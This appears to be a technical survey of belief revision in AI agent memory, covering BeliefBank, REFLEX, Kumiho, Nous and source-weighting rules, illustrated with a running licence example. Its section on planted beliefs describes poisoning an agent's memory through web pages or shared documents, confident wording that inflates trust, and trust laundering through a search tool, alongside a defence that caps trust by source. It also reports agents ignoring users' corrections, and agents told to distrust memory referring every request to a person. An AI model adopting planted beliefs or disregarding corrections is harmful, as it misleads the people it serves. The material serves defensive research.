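No program can store a full belief set, because it is infinite. "The company may use D" alone implies "the company may use D or it is raining" and endlessly many similar statements. Programs therefore work with a belief base, a finite list of the beliefs that someone entered. How people write this list affects which beliefs survive a later change. Suppose two assistants both believe that the company may use D and may sell M. One stores these as separate facts. The other stores the permission to use D and the rule that the company may sell M exactly when it may use D. If both learn that the company may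 not use D, the first still believes that the company may sell M, while the second believes that it may not.

A belief base can also hold a contradiction temporarily. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent belief sets are identical, and an agent that reached one could not tell its good beliefs from its bad ones. A program with a finite base can record the notice next to the permission and resolve the conflict later. Most stores receive information this way.

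Belief revision remains computationally hard even with finite bases. Almeida and Casals give the worst-case complexity of AGM revision as co-NP-complete, and all known algorithms take exponential time on the hardest problems of this kind. Practical systems therefore approximate, for example by stopping after a fixed time or checking only nearby beliefs, but a local change can leave a conflict elsewhere in the store. The worst case may be rare in stores of moderate size, since Kassner and colleagues found exact solutions for graphs averaging over 350 nodes.

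### BeliefBank and weighted MaxSAT

*BeliefBank* uses numerical penalties instead of a ranking. Each belief is a triple (s, l, w) of sentence, label and weight, such as ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). The weight, between 0 and 1, comes from the language model's confidence in its answer.

Each constraint also has a weight. The rule "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" might have a weight of 0.8. The system uses two rules to state that nothing is both a bird and a fish: "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, then X is not a bird."

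A solver then looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the lowest total penalty, which is a weighted MaxSAT problem. Changing a belief's label adds that belief's weight to the penalty, and breaking a rule adds the rule's weight. BeliefBank also scaled the model's confidences by a factor tuned on separate data, because otherwise the solver might change too many answers or too few.

In one case, the model believed that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. It also believed that a pine was a tree, so denying that it was a plant would have broken the rule that trees are plants, along with several others. The solver instead denied that a pine was a vertebrate, which carried a smaller penalty.

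The team measured consistency with the formula

consistency = 1 − (number of broken rules) / (number of rules that apply),

where a rule applies if the system believes its condition, and is broken if the system also rejects its conclusion. If ten rules apply and the system breaks two, its consistency is 0.8.

BeliefBank also feeds stored beliefs back to the model. In the experiments, the model wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the question included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The system adds three beliefs to each question, either random beliefs about the same animal or plant or the ones that would conflict most with a possible answer.

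The team tested this on 12,525 simple facts about 85 animals and plants. The questions arrived in ten batches, and the table shows the scores after the last one:

| System | F1 score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback with random beliefs on the subject | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback with the most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Using the solver and relevant feedback together gave an F1 score of 86.6. The model never changed, so all the improvement came from the store around it. When a person corrected the bad beliefs after the first batch (only about six on average), the final F1 score and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

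The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The team labelled some basic facts by hand but inferred most of the correct answers from the same rules that the solver enforces, so the solver's output will naturally agree with them. The model also accepted too many false statements, an unusual weakness that exclusion rules are good at correcting. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. A current model would make far fewer mistakes of this kind, leaving less for the rules to correct.

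The solver also introduced errors. The model had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several weak rules, based on traits such as catching mice and having a tail, together outweighed a strong rule that pointed the other way. Feedback could also cause new errors by showing the model its earlier mistakes. After the model had wrongly denied that a poodle is a mammal, seeing that answer again led it to deny that a poodle is a dog.

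### The licence example in numbers

Suppose the assistant holds the permission to use D with a confidence of 0.9 and the notice of withdrawal with 0.8. A rule with a weight of 1.0 states that they can't both be right. (BeliefBank would write this as two rules, which would double the penalty for breaking it.) The solver has four options:

| Permission | Notice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 1.0 for breaking the rule |
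| Keep | Drop | 0.8 |
| Drop | Keep | 0.9 |
| Drop | Drop | 1.7 |

The easiest option is to drop the notice, so the assistant still believes that it may use D. This is semi-revision, in which new information can be rejected.

The assistant then checks D's licence page, which allows only non-commercial use. It gives this page a confidence of 0.7 and adds another rule with a weight of 1.0, because the page and the permission can't both be right either. Keeping all three statements would break both rules, for a penalty of 2.0. Keeping only the permission would mean dropping the notice and the page, for a penalty of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, while dropping only the permission still has a penalty of 0.9. The solver therefore drops the permission, although each of the new documents has a lower confidence than the old record.

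The margin in the first case was only 0.1, and a slightly different estimate of the notice's reliability would have reversed the decision. A solver normally returns just the best answer. Before an irreversible step such as selling M, a program should also get the next-best answer and refer the conflict to a person if their scores are close.

Raw confidences also make poor penalties. A source that is right half the time provides no information about a yes-or-no question. Yet dropping a statement with a confidence of 0.5 costs 0.5, so two such statements would outweigh a permission held at 0.9. If the sources are independent and the rules are certain, the solver finds the most probable combination only when dropping a statement of probability p costs

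ln(p / (1 − p)).

This penalty is 0 for a confidence of 0.5, 0.85 for 0.7, 1.39 for 0.8 and 2.20 for 0.9. On this scale, the notice and the licence page together outweigh the permission by only 2.23 to 2.20, compared with 1.5 to 0.9 using the raw numbers. Adding up many weak penalties may also have helped turn the rat into a cat.

After the solver drops the permission to use D, the stored belief that the company may sell M stays true, because the rule "if the company may use D, it may sell M" isn't broken when its condition is false. One remedy is to add a reverse rule, "the company may sell M only if it may use D", and BeliefBank has weaker rules of this type. But suppose the assistant also gave the permission to sell M a confidence of, say, 0.9. Dropping the permission to use D would then mean either dropping both beliefs, for a total penalty of 1.8, or keeping the permission to sell M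 and breaking the reverse rule, for a total of 1.9. The penalty for rejecting the notice and the licence page is only 1.5, so the solver would reject both documents. The assistant would in effect have counted its own conclusion as extra evidence for the premise. It is safer to give derived beliefs no weight and to use their recorded justifications to decide when to withdraw them.

### When the world has changed

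In both versions of the example, the solver treats the documents as conflicting reports about a single fixed fact, so it performs a revision when a withdrawal calls for an update. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* (Friedman and Halpern, 1999) describes revision as deciding which old beliefs to discard, and update as working out what change in the world led to the new observation. If a database places a table in Office 1 and a new entry places it in Office 2, someone probably moved the table.

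The two can lead to different conclusions from almost the same information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells the agent that there is a book on the table, it should conclude that there is no magazine. But if someone tells it that a book has just been put there, it shouldn't conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along.

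Adding dates to beliefs removes much of the difficulty. Rewriting "the company may use D" as "the company could use D on 3 February" gives a statement whose truth can't change later. Friedman and Halpern showed that when every statement includes its time, a process that follows the usual postulates for update very nearly satisfies those for revision. The difference between update and revision therefore depends largely on the language used to express the beliefs.

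The solver can use such statements too. Suppose the assistant stores these four entries:

- The company could use D commercially on 3 February (0.9).
- The owner withdrew permission on 1 March (0.8).
- If the owner withdrew permission on 1 March, the company can't use D on 10 March (1.0).
- If the company could use D on 3 February, it still can on 10 March (0.3).

The last entry is an assumption that things usually stay as they are, and its weight is made up for the example. The solution that violates the least total weight, 0.3, now gives up that assumption and keeps both documents. The assistant correctly concludes that it had permission and lost it.

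The result still depends on the assumption's weight, and the solver would reject the notice again if that weight were above 0.8. Under a better version, permission continues unless the owner withdraws it. The assistant can then accept the notice without breaking any rule. An outlist in Doyle's system allows for exceptions in much the same way.

The licence page is harder to interpret because it has no date. The owner may have changed it in March, or it may always have allowed only non-commercial use and the company misread it. Either way, the company must stop using D. But selling a copy of M on 20 February would have breached the licence only if the restriction was already there. Friedman and Halpern found that the standard theory of update always explains a surprising observation as the result of a recent change. A system that treated every conflict as an update would therefore assume that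 the page had changed and would never check the February sale.

They also point out that in both theories, an observation gives the agent reason to believe only its content. Most observations reveal more. Someone trekking in Nepal who "observes" that it is raining in Boston has probably also learned that there is cable television in Nepal. Similarly, an owner who withdraws a permission implies that it once existed. The notice should therefore raise the assistant's confidence in the old permission for February, although the solver's first version treated the two as conflicting.

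### REFLEX and rules supplied by the model

BeliefBank depends on people to write its rules. REFLEX gets them from the language model. It handles a multiple-choice question in five steps:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It asks the model for premises that would together imply the statement, then for premises behind those premises, up to a fixed depth. This is called backward chaining.
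3. It asks the model whether it believes each statement and whether each set of premises really implies its conclusion, and it records the model's confidence.
4. It pairs each statement with its negation and adds a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. It also adds a rule that at least one of the possible answers must be true and a weaker rule that no more than one should be.
5. It uses a MaxSAT solver to find the cheapest set of changes, then discards any rules that the result still breaks.

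In the ice example, the model's beliefs were that heating ice melts it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that heating ice does not leave a puddle. The solver changed the third belief, and REFLEX chose the right answer. The solver can also reject a rule when breaking it carries a smaller penalty than changing a belief.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions, using a model with 11 billion parameters:

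| Question set | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339 questions) | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

Pairing each statement with its negation contributed the most to consistency. Removing those pairs lowered it from 96.1% to 90.4% on a development set, while removing the rules the model had generated lowered it to 93.8%.

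The gain in consistency is unsurprising, because the solver was set up to reduce conflicts with the same rules that the measure counts. Accuracy hardly changed, which is more informative. A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which belief is at fault, and the solver can use only the model's own confidence to choose. In one case, the model assigned high confidence to two false premises, that a river delta is a reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water. The solver made the beliefs consistent by changing a correct answer to an incorrect one.

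The team examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the system had failed to correct a false belief, and in about 30% it had missed an important rule. For example, when asked what a person can't survive losing, it chose a lung over the liver because it had never generated the rule that people can live with one lung. About 10% involved bad rules. In one, the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour from the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement. A solver can't easily reject such a rule if the model has high confidence in it.

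REFLEX provides an explanation that a person can check. Kassner and colleagues call these explanations faithful because the final answer comes from the displayed graph, but they don't claim that the graph shows the reasoning inside the language model. In the licence example, a lawyer could see that two documents outweighed the permission and could correct the weight of either document, whether or not the graph matched anything inside the model.

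Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with larger models, but left that to future work. Later evidence is mostly indirect. Park mentions Belief-R, a 2024 test in which language models revised beliefs poorly, and a 2026 project that applies a related solver method to conversations with several turns. A solver would probably find fewer simple contradictions to repair in the best models from Smolin and Wilder's experiments, but strong models still lose track of evidence over several turns in Xu and colleagues' puzzles. These results suggest that solvers are now more useful for handling changes in the evidence over a long task than for repairing simple conflicts within one question, but none of the studies tests REFLEX with a stronger model.

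### Kumiho's formal guarantees

Kumiho revises a belief without a solver, by adding a version to the chain and moving the tag "current" to it. Its belief base consists of whatever the tags point to. Park presents proofs that this procedure satisfies Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. He also claims that Kumiho satisfies two postulates for contraction from finite belief bases, Relevance and Core-Retainment. Both allow a program to remove a belief only if it helped to imply the one that the program is giving up.

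The proofs use a very simple logic, in which each stored fact is independent of all the others. "The user prefers warm tones" and "the user prefers cool tones" don't contradict each other in this logic, so Consistency holds almost automatically. Park acknowledges that the logic can't express that two statuses exclude each other or that a topic has at most one active preference. It also couldn't express the rule that the permission and the notice exclude each other. If the two were in separate entries, both could be current and the store would still count as consistent.

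This simplicity also undermines some of the proofs. Vacuity requires the system to keep every old belief that the new one doesn't contradict. Warm and cool tones are compatible in Park's logic, so Kumiho should keep both preferences, but its procedure removes the older one. Relevance and Core-Retainment fail when one version contains several beliefs. If the permission for D and the training record of M are in the same version, withdrawing the permission also removes the training record, even though the record didn't help imply the permission. Park acknowledges in the proof that the two have no logical connection and argues that being stored together is enough, but the postulates require a logical connection. Relevance and Core-Retainment don't fail in this way if each version holds a single belief, which Kumiho allows.

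Park leaves open whether Kumiho satisfies the two supplementary AGM postulates. To prove that it does, he would have to show that Kumiho's choices follow a suitable ranking of beliefs, and he doesn't construct one.

He deliberately rejects Recovery. If a version contains beliefs A, B and C and the system withdraws A, all three leave the current store. Adding A again creates a new version that contains only A. B and C return only if someone restores the old version. This makes sense for a store that keeps its history, because a new reason to believe A isn't necessarily a reason to believe B and C, as the Cleopatra example shows.

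Park also ran 49 automated tests of the seven claimed postulates, and Kumiho passed them all. The tests included ten quick revisions of the same entry, long chains of dependencies and entries with similar names such as "color" and "colour". The results are good evidence that the software carries out the operations as designed in those cases. They don't fill the gaps in the proofs, and because Park wrote the tests for his own definitions, they are unlikely to expose a fault in those definitions. The formal procedure also assumes that the right entry to revise is already known, but in practice the language model has to identify it. Park notes that the tests don't measure whether the revisions improve what an agent does.

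Even after a correct revision, a search can still return the old belief, as happened in the running Kumiho system. A user told Kumiho on 5 February that their favourite colour was blue and on 7 February that it was now black. Kumiho created the new version and moved the tag as intended, but a later search for "favorite color" returned both versions and ranked blue first, with a score of 4.70 against 3.27 for black. Park's formal definition would have excluded the old version from the search. The agent instead relied on an instruction in its prompt to prefer the newer memory.

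## Weighing sources and keeping out planted beliefs

Kumiho's agent was told to prefer the newer memory. This rule, called last-write-wins, is the simplest way to handle conflicting reports. A system can instead keep the report from the most reliable source or combine all the reports into one probability. Each rule can lead to a different belief from the same messages.

### Three rules for one disputed fact

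The rules are easiest to compare on a question whose answer doesn't change. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to the belief that D's licence allowed commercial use on 3 February. A notice then states that the licence never allowed it, and notices of this kind are right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | ¬H) P(¬H)].

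The belief that the licence permits commercial use starts at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The notice has a probability of 0.2 if the licence did allow commercial use and 0.8 if it didn't, so each independent notice divides the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The first notice lowers the belief to 0.69, and a second lowers it to 0.36.

| What arrives, in order | Newest wins | Most reliable wins | Probabilities combined |
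|---|---|---|---|
| One contrary notice | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed, 0.69 |
| A second, independent notice | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed, 0.36 |
| An old copy of the permission | Allowed | Allowed | Still 0.36, if the store recognises the copy |

Under last-write-wins, the program changes its belief at the first notice and changes it again when somebody forwards an old file. Under the most-reliable rule, it never changes the belief, because it compares reports one at a time, so ten notices with a reliability of 0.8 count for no more than one. Combining probabilities lets weaker evidence add up, but the program needs to know how reliable each report is and whether the reports are independent. It must also assume that the fact hasn't changed, so the method can't handle the withdrawal of 1 March.

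### Two notices from one source

If the second notice is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence, and belief in the permission stays at 0.69. A program that counted the copy as independent would lower that to 0.36 and reverse the belief. Many cases lie in between. For example, two colleagues may have read the same email, and each may have misread it. If the correlation between their being right is 0.5, their notices together divide the odds by 6, compared with 16 for independent notices and 4 for copies, and belief in the permission is then 0.60.

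In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested how current models handle such dependence. They generated 2,976 small puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each give three reports. Each report has a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt states how strongly one source's reports depend on each other, so a program can compute the exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3.0 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1.0 if they are copies.

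A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. On the 744 puzzles where the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction every time, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. A perfect reasoner's error would rise by almost exactly the same amount, so both models must have been combining the reports nearly perfectly without the instruction. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of these puzzles, and its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. It is therefore a poor default. The exact degree of dependence is rarely known in a real store, but provenance records can at least show that two notices quote the same email.

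### When the newest record should win

The last-write-wins rule is correct when a later record replaces an earlier one by definition, as with numbered versions of a document. *MemTxn* (2026) restricts the rule to this kind of data and notes that applying it doesn't establish what is true. Even with such data, a model that sees both versions may pick the wrong one.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used a benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B the newest version of a fact and three unrelated statements, it answered all 74 questions correctly. When they swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete version of the fact, it answered 33 correctly (44.6%), and every wrong answer was the old value. The same swap lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 100% to 87.8%. On the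 full set of 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved evidence grew from 64 to 512 tokens, although the evidence always included the newest statement.

Both models are small, and the updates are invented. One update makes Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the "obsolete" answer, Beaumarchais, is also what the models learned in training. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an old record from that of training.

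Should a program apply the freshness rule instead of the model? A paper of June 2026 argued for this under the title *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. Its revised version, by Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, reaches a weaker conclusion. On the same benchmark, they gave GPT-4o-mini ten retrieved statements per question and compared three methods:

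| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the gain came from making the model list the candidates first. Once it had a clean list, it could usually find the highest number itself. Part of the gain may also have come from running the direct method with more randomness. Code still has advantages that an average score doesn't capture, because it makes the same choice every time and people can inspect the rule.

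The method didn't help on 45 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chats. It answered 26 correctly, while the direct method answered 29. One question it missed was about a user's previous status, which a program that always takes the newest record can't supply.

Sometimes nothing indicates which of two conflicting reports is later or better. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 such cases, in which two reports put an object in different places and a later check settled the matter. A last-write-wins rule can be right only by luck in these cases. A store that recorded both reports as contested, then resolved them when the check arrived, answered 97.9% of the later questions correctly. A store of raw text usually revealed the conflict, but after the check its answers were right only 57.1% of the time.

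*LatticeMind* (2026), a memory for teams of agents, combines several rules for choosing between conflicting claims. For claims about the state of software, it compares the strength of the evidence and the dates, uses a language model only to break ties, and keeps the losing claim, marked as contested or superseded. Recognizing that a conflict should stay open is harder. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 cases that have no single right answer, and a detector that looked for opposed wording caught only 18.1% of the conflicts.

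### Nous and the value of a reliability figure

Nous, the memory that Pranav Singh built for *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, combines probabilities. It keeps one distribution for each attribute of each person or thing. Every new claim has a reliability r. The program gives the claimed value a likelihood of r, divides the remaining 1 − r among the other values, and applies Bayes' rule. It also measures how surprising the claim was, in bits:

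S = −log₂ p(claimed value).

When the permission has a probability of 0.9, a message confirming it carries 0.15 bits of surprise and a message denying it carries 3.3 bits. For each change to a belief, Nous stores the distributions before and after, the surprise, the time and the text of the evidence, so people can trace the belief to the messages that changed it.

A belief that nothing refreshes drifts towards uncertainty. With n possible values, its probability after time t is

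pₜ(v) = λᵗ p₀(v) + (1 − λᵗ) / n,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed. If λ were 0.99 per day, a belief of 0.9 in the permission would fall to 0.7 after 69 days. That would suit a person's whereabouts much better than their date of birth, and Nous can use a different λ for each attribute. Singh's experiments provide no evidence on whether decay helps.

They do show how much Nous's accuracy depends on r. In a simulation without a language model, Nous predicted the current value 67.1% of the time when r was the same for every claim, worse than last-write-wins (73.5%). When r matched each source's true reliability, Nous scored 100%. Singh says Bayesian updating made no difference on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ordinary long conversations, because the reliability figures were missing.

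To get r from text, Singh had a language model rate the wording of each claim. "Maybe" and "I think" lower the rating, and "confirmed" and "definitely" raise it. The test had 60 invented scenarios of five kinds. In each, the system receives statements about one attribute, which vary in confidence and are sometimes false, and must give the attribute's current value.

| Kind of scenario | Nous | Last-write-wins | Model reading every statement |
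|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value with false remarks | 100% | 42% | 75% |
| Conflict between reliable and unreliable claims | 100% | 25% | 83% |
| Clear change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False claims sound confident, true ones hesitant | 0% | 42% | 17% |

Singh reports averages of 100% for Nous, 67% for last-write-wins and 90% for the model, but these leave out the last row. Including it lowers the averages to 80%, 62% and 75%. The percentages are consistent with 12 scenarios of each kind. If so, Nous's lead of 100% to 90% over the model comes from five scenarios. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current model might close that gap.

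More importantly, the advantage depends on confident claims tending to be true. Singh built the first four kinds that way, but people are often confidently wrong. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) instead learns how reliable each adviser is in each context from past advice that later proved right or wrong. A simple reliability estimate for a source that was right k times out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 0.75 for a source that was right eight times out of ten and 0.5 for one with no record, whose claims then leave a yes-or-no belief unchanged.

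### Hindsight, BeliefMem and the Belief Engine

Three other systems attach numbers to beliefs but update them by different formulas. In the table, each system starts with the permission at 0.9 and then receives one contrary notice with a strength of 0.8. The step size for Hindsight and the uptake for the Belief Engine are assumptions.

| System | Permission after the notice | What sets the change |
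|---|---|---|
| Nous | 0.69 | The old probability and the notice's reliability |
| Hindsight | 0.70 | A fixed step of 0.1, doubled for a contradiction |
| BeliefMem | 0.25, beside "not allowed" at 0.80 | A fixed score for any contradicted candidate |
| Belief Engine | 0.83 | The argument's strength, at full uptake |

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, separate an agent's opinions from the facts it has recorded. When a new fact arrives, a language model judges whether it reinforces, weakens or contradicts an opinion. The program then raises the opinion's confidence by one step, lowers it by one step, or lowers it by two, respectively. The formula for this update has no term for who reported the fact. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, object that when confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.55, the system has no record of which facts caused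 the drop.

Hindsight raised a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LongMemEval from 39.0% to 83.6%, but those questions test recall of facts, so the result is little evidence of whether Hindsight's opinions change sensibly. *Resolving memory conflicts* (2026), a later account by Vectorize, the company behind Hindsight, describes a background job that searches for stored observations a new fact might contradict.

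BeliefMem, the system in *Belief Memory*, keeps several candidate conclusions for each attribute. If an agent's calls to an online service keep timing out, it can hold "the service has failed" beside "the service is limiting requests" and try again later. Evidence of strength Δ raises a candidate's score p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a limit of 0.99. If the evidence supports a rival, the candidate drops to 0.25, whatever its score was before. New candidates start at 0.7 or more, so the newest claim goes straight to the top even against a long run of earlier evidence. In ranking, BeliefMem is therefore close to last-write-wins, though it keeps the losing candidate visible. A copied notice would also raise "not allowed" from 0.80 to 0.96. The scores needn't add up to one, and the paper calls them confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

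BeliefMem completed 58.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, compared with 54.0% for the next-best memory. After researchers planted false conclusions in its memory, it corrected them nearly twice as often as a version that stored single conclusions. On the LoCoMo benchmark, BeliefMem scored 42.4 and the single-conclusion version scored 22.6. But an older version of Mem0, which also stores single conclusions, scored 35.2 in the same tests, so the single-conclusion version of BeliefMem was probably missing other useful features besides the record of uncertainty.

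Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, set out to simulate people in a debate. Their program adds up the arguments for and against a proposition on the scale of log-odds:

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ),

where pᵢ is +1 or −1 for the argument's side and sᵢ is its strength, from 0 to 1. The weight γᵢ is the "anchoring" for the agent's initial arguments and the "uptake" for later ones. If neither exceeds 1, a contrary argument can at most halve the odds, so a belief held at 9 to 1 survives three of them and falls to the fourth. That may be realistic for a debater, but it is far too slow for a licence notice from the owner.

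The Belief Engine also guards against repetition by keeping only the stronger of two similar arguments on the same side. It compares their wording rather than their sources, so it could discard one of two independent accounts that are worded alike, and count a reworded copy as a new argument. Yang and colleagues tested the engine on 2,495 records of people's opinions before and after online discussions. It predicted the final opinions with an error of 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1, only slightly better than assuming that nobody had changed their mind (0.489).

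### Planted beliefs and trust in sources

None of these three systems has a separate score for how much to trust a source. This is a weakness when strangers can write text that the agent reads. Someone without access to the agent's store can put a false statement in a web page or shared document, and the agent may save it and act on it weeks later.

Confident wording makes false beliefs easier to plant. Kwon had agents decide on access requests using a remembered claim, and found that they responded mainly to how certain the claim sounded and much less to its stated source. Labelling the memory "unverified" helped with some models but not others. Telling agents to distrust it made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When agents had a reliable staff directory as a second source, all three models tested made the right decision every time.

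Singh's wording-based ratings have the same flaw. False statements in an authoritative style received an average reliability rating of 0.96, and hedged ones received 0.25. This shows that a writer can control the rating, but not how often a commercial product would make the same error, because Singh wrote the statements and designed the rater.

Singh's defence caps trust by the standing of the source:

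r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording).

Hesitant wording can lower a claim's reliability, but no wording can raise it above the cap. Singh tested this in a simulation where four trusted reports established a belief before an attacker sent false reports through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the system adopted the false value. Each figure is based on 400 trials.

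| Memory | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defence held for channels with a trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. Under the formula, a report trusted at 0.5 doesn't change the odds between two possible values, which explains the boundary. A report trusted at 0.2 counts as evidence for the other value, so repeating a false one strengthens the true belief. But with ten possible values, a report trusted at 0.2 would favour its own claim over each alternative by 0.2 to about 0.09, and enough repetition could establish a false belief. A safer program would give reports from untrusted channels no weight.

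A cap also fails if a claim loses the label of its original source. Suppose a trusted search tool reads an untrusted page and passes on its claim. If the store gives the claim the tool's level of trust, the false value again wins 100% of the time, compared with 0% if the claim keeps the page's low trust. Singh assigned the trust levels by hand and did not build the label tracking, which is the difficult part because every summary and tool result would need to carry the labels of its sources.

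Recorded justifications could include much of this information. A system should trust a conclusion no more than the weakest premise the conclusion depends on, unless a separate justification supports it more strongly.

The cap also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent accurate reports through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy on the contradiction tests fell from 100% to 54%. The first sign that D's owner has withdrawn permission might well be a post on a public forum. The assistant shouldn't drop its belief that the permission still holds because of that post, but it can mark the belief as contested and check the owner's licence page before the next sale.

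## Getting the model to act on what the store says

Suppose the assistant has checked D's licence page, accepted the withdrawal and marked the app's launch as no longer allowed. The language model can still tell someone to go ahead with the launch, because the store's entry is only one line among many in its context window. In STALE, models often had the new evidence in context and still answered based on the old belief.

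*Operative Contexts* (ICML 2026) distinguishes stored memory from the operative context, the information that guides an agent's behaviour. For example, the store may record that a claim was withdrawn while an old email quoted in the conversation still steers the model. The paper calls this silent contextual misalignment when the user can't see it. It also proposes stress tests, including tests of whether an agent keeps a memory within its proper scope and preserves uncertainty. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes finer distinctions. A system can preserve a record without retrieving it, retrieve it without using it, or use it without performing any better.

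### How often models ignore what they can see

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between seeing a rule and following it. They collected 142 cases from 32 long transcripts in which a coding agent violated a user's correction. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent deleted its temporary files. The tasks themselves never mentioned the preferences being checked. The table gives averages over six models.

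| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria, plus a checker | 70.1% |

Showing agents only the relevant rules worked no better than showing them all, so finding the right entry wasn't the main difficulty. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. In the last row, both the form of the rules and the checking changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A model might also take a legal restriction more seriously than a preference about temporary files.

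Part of the explanation is that a correction doesn't erase what it corrects. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight open models in dialogues where users look for things such as restaurants and sometimes change their minds. After a change, the models' internal signals at each mention still revealed the value given there, old or new. Blocking a model's access to one mention lowered the log-odds of that value by 14.7 on average while the value was current, and by 6.3 after the user had replaced it. Some drop is expected in both cases, but the second would have been small if the models had fully discarded the old value. Four turns after a change, four of the models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

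A statement can still influence a model after the text explicitly corrects it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used texts that say a meeting is on Thursday and then correct the day to Monday. In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were about 2 to 10 times as high as when the Thursday sentence was about a dinner instead, though the models could still prefer Monday. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found "belief inertia" in agents that act in simulated environments. The agents form a strong expectation after an action, and an observation that contradicts it changes their belief only slightly.

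### Five ways to connect the store to the answer

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put current beliefs in the prompt | The model can read them | A little more text |
| Hide or neutralise withdrawn beliefs | The store doesn't present them as current | Less history in view |
| Require a stored belief behind each claim | Each claim points to a current entry | More refusals |
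| Check the draft before release | A checker has looked for violations | More model calls and delay |
| Let a program decide | No guarded action breaks an enforced rule | Rule-writing, and some blocked legitimate work |

**Putting beliefs in the prompt** is the easiest method, and BeliefBank's feedback step used it. The result depends heavily on what else the prompt contains. When Poikarayil and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B about four retrieved statements, it correctly answered every question about facts that had never changed, but only 25.7% of questions about facts for which an older version existed. With about 34 statements, accuracy on the changed facts fell to 12.2%.

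Having the model list the matching facts before it answers helps with such version conflicts. Reddy and Challaram extended this method to questions that depend on several linked facts. Their program splits the question into steps and finds the newest fact at each one. On the longest histories, it answered 27% of the questions with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with GPT-4o, while none of 22 published systems exceeded 7%. Most of the remaining failures began with a mistake at the first step, which made the later steps wrong too.

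**Hiding withdrawn beliefs** removes one source of this competition. Tether similarly presents an outdated pass as unsettled and hides the dependency links from the agent. But the program controls only what comes from the store, and the February permission may still be in the conversation. The program should still keep the old entry for questions about the past. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), many plain-text memories can't mark an entry as superseded, so they can only delete it.

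A withdrawn belief can also be worth testing again. *Belief Memory* points out that an agent that stores only "the service has failed" is less likely to retry the service. The agent may then never find out that the service works again. If the notice is still in doubt, "unsettled: check the owner's page" would therefore be a better entry for the licence than a flat prohibition.

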